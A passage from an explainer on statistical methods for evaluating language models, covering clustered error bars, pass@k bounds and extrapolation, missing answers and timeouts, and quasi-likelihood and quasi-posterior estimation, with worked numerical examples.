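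The Bayesian model's intervals also need careful interpretation. On the terminal-code prompts, the naive interval for Mamba-2.8B's rate of successful attacks was 22% to 40%, and the clustered one was 24% to 28%. The clustered interval is narrower because it describes the average of the clusters already in the benchmark and leaves out the uncertainty from drawing new ones. The estimate moved from 31% to 26% because weighting clusters equally changes the quantity being estimated, as it does for passages of unequal size.

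A second-moment analysis can test whether similarly worded prompts have more similar scores, without assuming a common success rate. The evaluator adds a matrix $Z_{\text{wording}}$ to the covariance, whose entries are the similarities between pairs of prompt embeddings, and estimates its coefficient with the Pearson function. A coefficient near zero would mean that wording has no noticeable effect on how similar the scores are. Even if the coefficient is large, how to compute the error bar still depends on how the benchmark's writers chose the prompts.

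### What two moments cannot determine

Evaluators of coding and mathematics models often report pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. Write $q_i=1-p_i$ for the chance that one attempt at item $i$ fails. If attempts are independent given the item,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\operatorname{E}[q_i^k],$$

so pass@$k$ depends on the $k$th moment of the failure rate. In the passage example, $q_i$ has mean 0.30 and variance 0.105. Therefore $\operatorname{E}[q_i^2]=0.30^2+0.105=0.195$, and pass@2 is exactly 80.5%.

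For pass@4, the first two moments give only a range. For every $q$ between 0 and 1,

$$q(q-0.65)^2(q+1.3)\ge0,\qquad (1-q)(q-0.15)^2(q+1.3)\ge0.$$

Multiplying out and rearranging gives

$$1.2675q^2-0.54925q\ \le\ q^4\ \le\ 1.3675q^2-0.39675q+0.02925.$$

Both outer expressions contain only $q$ and $q^2$, so their averages follow from the two known moments. They put $\operatorname{E}[q_i^4]$ between 0.0824 and 0.1769, and pass@4 between 82.3% and 91.8%. Neither limit can be improved, because some population of questions reaches each of them:

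| Success rates of the questions | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6% never solved, the rest solved 85% of the time | 70% | 80.5% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| Beta distribution with parameters 0.7 and 0.3 | 70% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 98.7% |
| 53.8% always solved, the rest solved 35% of the time | 70% | 80.5% | 91.8% | 100.0% |

*Beyond the Singular* (2025) models a benchmark by giving the items' success rates a mean and a standard deviation, without specifying their distribution. This is enough to calculate the error bar on the average score, which is the same in all three rows, but not to distinguish the rows.

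A full model fills the gap by assuming a shape for the distribution across questions. The beta distribution gives 87.7%, and normally distributed question effects give about 87.5%. Their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right, because both distributions are smooth and neither allows for a separate group of impossible questions.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give a practical reason to use the beta distribution. They estimated its two parameters by maximum likelihood from an average of between 1 and 100 attempts per problem, then predicted pass@$k$ for much larger $k$. Compared with a reference of 10,000 attempts per problem, their predictions were as good as or better than those of earlier methods in every setting they tried. Evaluators have to extrapolate to estimate how often a rare failure would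 occur among millions of users, and a fitted distribution is much better for this than a straight line through a few points.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove how much of such a prediction comes from the assumed shape. With $n$ attempts per problem, the counts of successes determine $n$ moments of the success rate and no more. Adding problems makes those moments more precise but doesn't reveal the next one. Singh and Singh applied this to a public set of 10,000 attempts per problem and calculated the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts:

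| Benchmark and model | Calculated from 10,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

The ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so a real study would have sampling error as well.

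A beta-binomial model fitted to 64 attempts per problem did worst on GSM8K, where it predicted that 0.001% of problems would stay unsolved after 1,000 attempts, about 200 times too few. One problem out of 127 caused nearly all of the error. Llama-3-70B solved it 13 times in 10,000 attempts and solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. The beta distribution that fits the other 126 problems gives almost no probability to such a low success rate. On MATH, the forecasts of unsolved problems were 33% and 43% too high. A random-effect distribution can therefore fit most of the data well and still fail badly in the tail, which determines pass@1,000.

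### Estimating pass@4 directly

With enough answers per item, the evaluator doesn't need the beta distribution or the bounds. For an item with $c_i$ correct answers out of $n\ge k$, the usual estimate is

$$s_i=1-\binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible sets of $k$ recorded answers that contain at least one success. With three correct answers out of ten, 35 of the 210 sets of four contain no success, so $s_i$ is 83.3%. Its expected value is exactly the item's own pass@4.

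Now $s_i$ is a new item score with its own mean and variance, and the second-moment method applies as before. In the passage example, each question has four answers and scores 1 if any of them is correct and 0 otherwise. If the average is 87.7%, the half-width is 4.6 points when questions are independent and 10.2 points when questions about the same passage always get the same score. The correlation of 0.20 for the old score doesn't carry over to the new one, but the clustered formula can estimate the half-width from the 40 passage averages of $s_i$.

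This seems the best approach whenever $k$ is small enough for it to be practical. For larger $k$, it would be sensible to give the model's forecast alongside the range that holds for any distribution.

### When answers are missing

Missing answers can be a reason to use a full likelihood even when the target is the plain average. Suppose an evaluator asks each question once and asks again only if the first answer was wrong. Out of 100 questions like those in the passage example, 70 are answered correctly the first time, and on average 10.5 of the 30 second attempts succeed. The share of recorded answers that are correct is then $80.5/130$, or 61.9%, although the model's accuracy is 70%.

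GEE with an independent working covariance gives 61.9%, because it weights all recorded answers equally. With an exchangeable working correlation of 0.2 it gives 65.6%, and with the true correlation of 0.5 it gives 70%. Such a design meets Liang and Zeger's condition on missing answers only if the working correlation is right. Maximum likelihood with a beta-binomial model gives 70%, since the second attempts only show how often questions that failed once fail again. In general, likelihood methods, unlike unweighted estimating equations, do not require a model of why answers are missing if the reason depends only on recorded answers and the model for the answers is right.

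Weighting is another remedy. If the evaluator also repeats a random fifth of the questions that the model got right, the unweighted average is 64.2%. Counting each of those extra answers five times brings the average back to 70% without assuming a distribution for the scores. This matters for adaptive testing, including the scheme of Kazdan and colleagues, which gives more attempts to the hardest problems.

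Timeouts are more difficult because whether an answer arrives may depend on the answer itself. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) gives three attempts by Qwen3-8B at one number-theory problem. The first ended in a correct answer after 1,478 tokens (the units of text a model generates), the second ended in a wrong answer after 3,032, and the third was cut off mid-calculation at the limit of 4,096. If long attempts tend to be wrong, dropping the unfinished ones inflates the score, and an ordinary likelihood fitted to the finished answers has the same bias.

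Suppose 100 of 800 answers time out and 560 of the other 700 are correct. Accuracy among finished answers is 80%, and the rate of correct answers within the limit is 70%. With no limit, the model would have scored between 70% and 82.5%, depending on how many of the unfinished answers would have been correct. For most benchmarks, the 70% is the most useful figure. Timeouts count as failures in that figure, so no score is missing and the usual error bar applies.

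Jiang and colleagues model length and correctness together. At each length $t$, an unfinished answer has one rate of finishing correctly, $h_1(t)$, and another of finishing wrongly, $h_2(t)$. An answer that finishes at $t$ contributes $h_1(t)S(t)$ to the likelihood if it is correct and $h_2(t)S(t)$ if it is wrong, where $S(t)$ is the probability that an answer is still unfinished at $t$. An answer that reaches the limit $C$ contributes $S(C)$, so it still counts as evidence about length.

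An evaluator could find the average success rate at any smaller token limit by rescoring the recorded answers, but the full model is useful for predicting results on new questions. Jiang and colleagues used it to choose a language model and a token limit for each mathematics problem. At hypothetical prices, this cut the average cost by 53% compared with a strong reference model, while accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.4%.

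### Combining quasi-likelihood with other models

An analyst can estimate item difficulties without specifying a full probability distribution. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combine right-or-wrong answers with the probabilities that some models assign to the correct option. A score of 0.83 can't come from a Bernoulli distribution, so they assume only that both kinds of score have the same mean, given a model's ability and an item's properties. They estimate the parameters by quasi-likelihood and take standard errors from a sandwich formula. This method doesn't assume a distribution for abilities or difficulties, but the formula for the mean has to be right. They warn that related language models break the assumption of independent clusters.

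For an analyst who wants a prior but doesn't trust a full model, Agnoletto and colleagues propose the quasi-posterior. It replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with the quasi-likelihood:

$$p(\mu\mid y)\propto p(\mu)\,e^{Q(\mu;y)}.$$

For right-or-wrong scores, $e^{Q}$ is the ordinary likelihood raised to the power $1/\phi$. With the passage example's dispersion of 5.7, the 560 correct and 240 wrong answers count as 98.2 correct and 42.1 wrong. A uniform prior then gives a beta distribution with parameters 99.2 and 43.1. Its central 95% interval runs from 62.0% to 77.0%, the same as the quasi-score interval.

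The discount also gives prior information its proper weight. A prior equivalent to 60 independent answers makes up 30% of the total here, but would make up only 7% if an analyst counted all 800 answers as independent.

Agnoletto and colleagues show that quasi-posterior intervals have the right coverage in large samples. Their theory assumes independent observations, so the analyst should estimate $\phi$ from passage totals with the Pearson dispersion formula. The quasi-posterior treats that estimate as exact, which makes the interval too narrow when there are few passages. A Bayesian hierarchical model would include uncertainty about the correlations, but it would need a prior for the correlations and a distribution for the passage effects.
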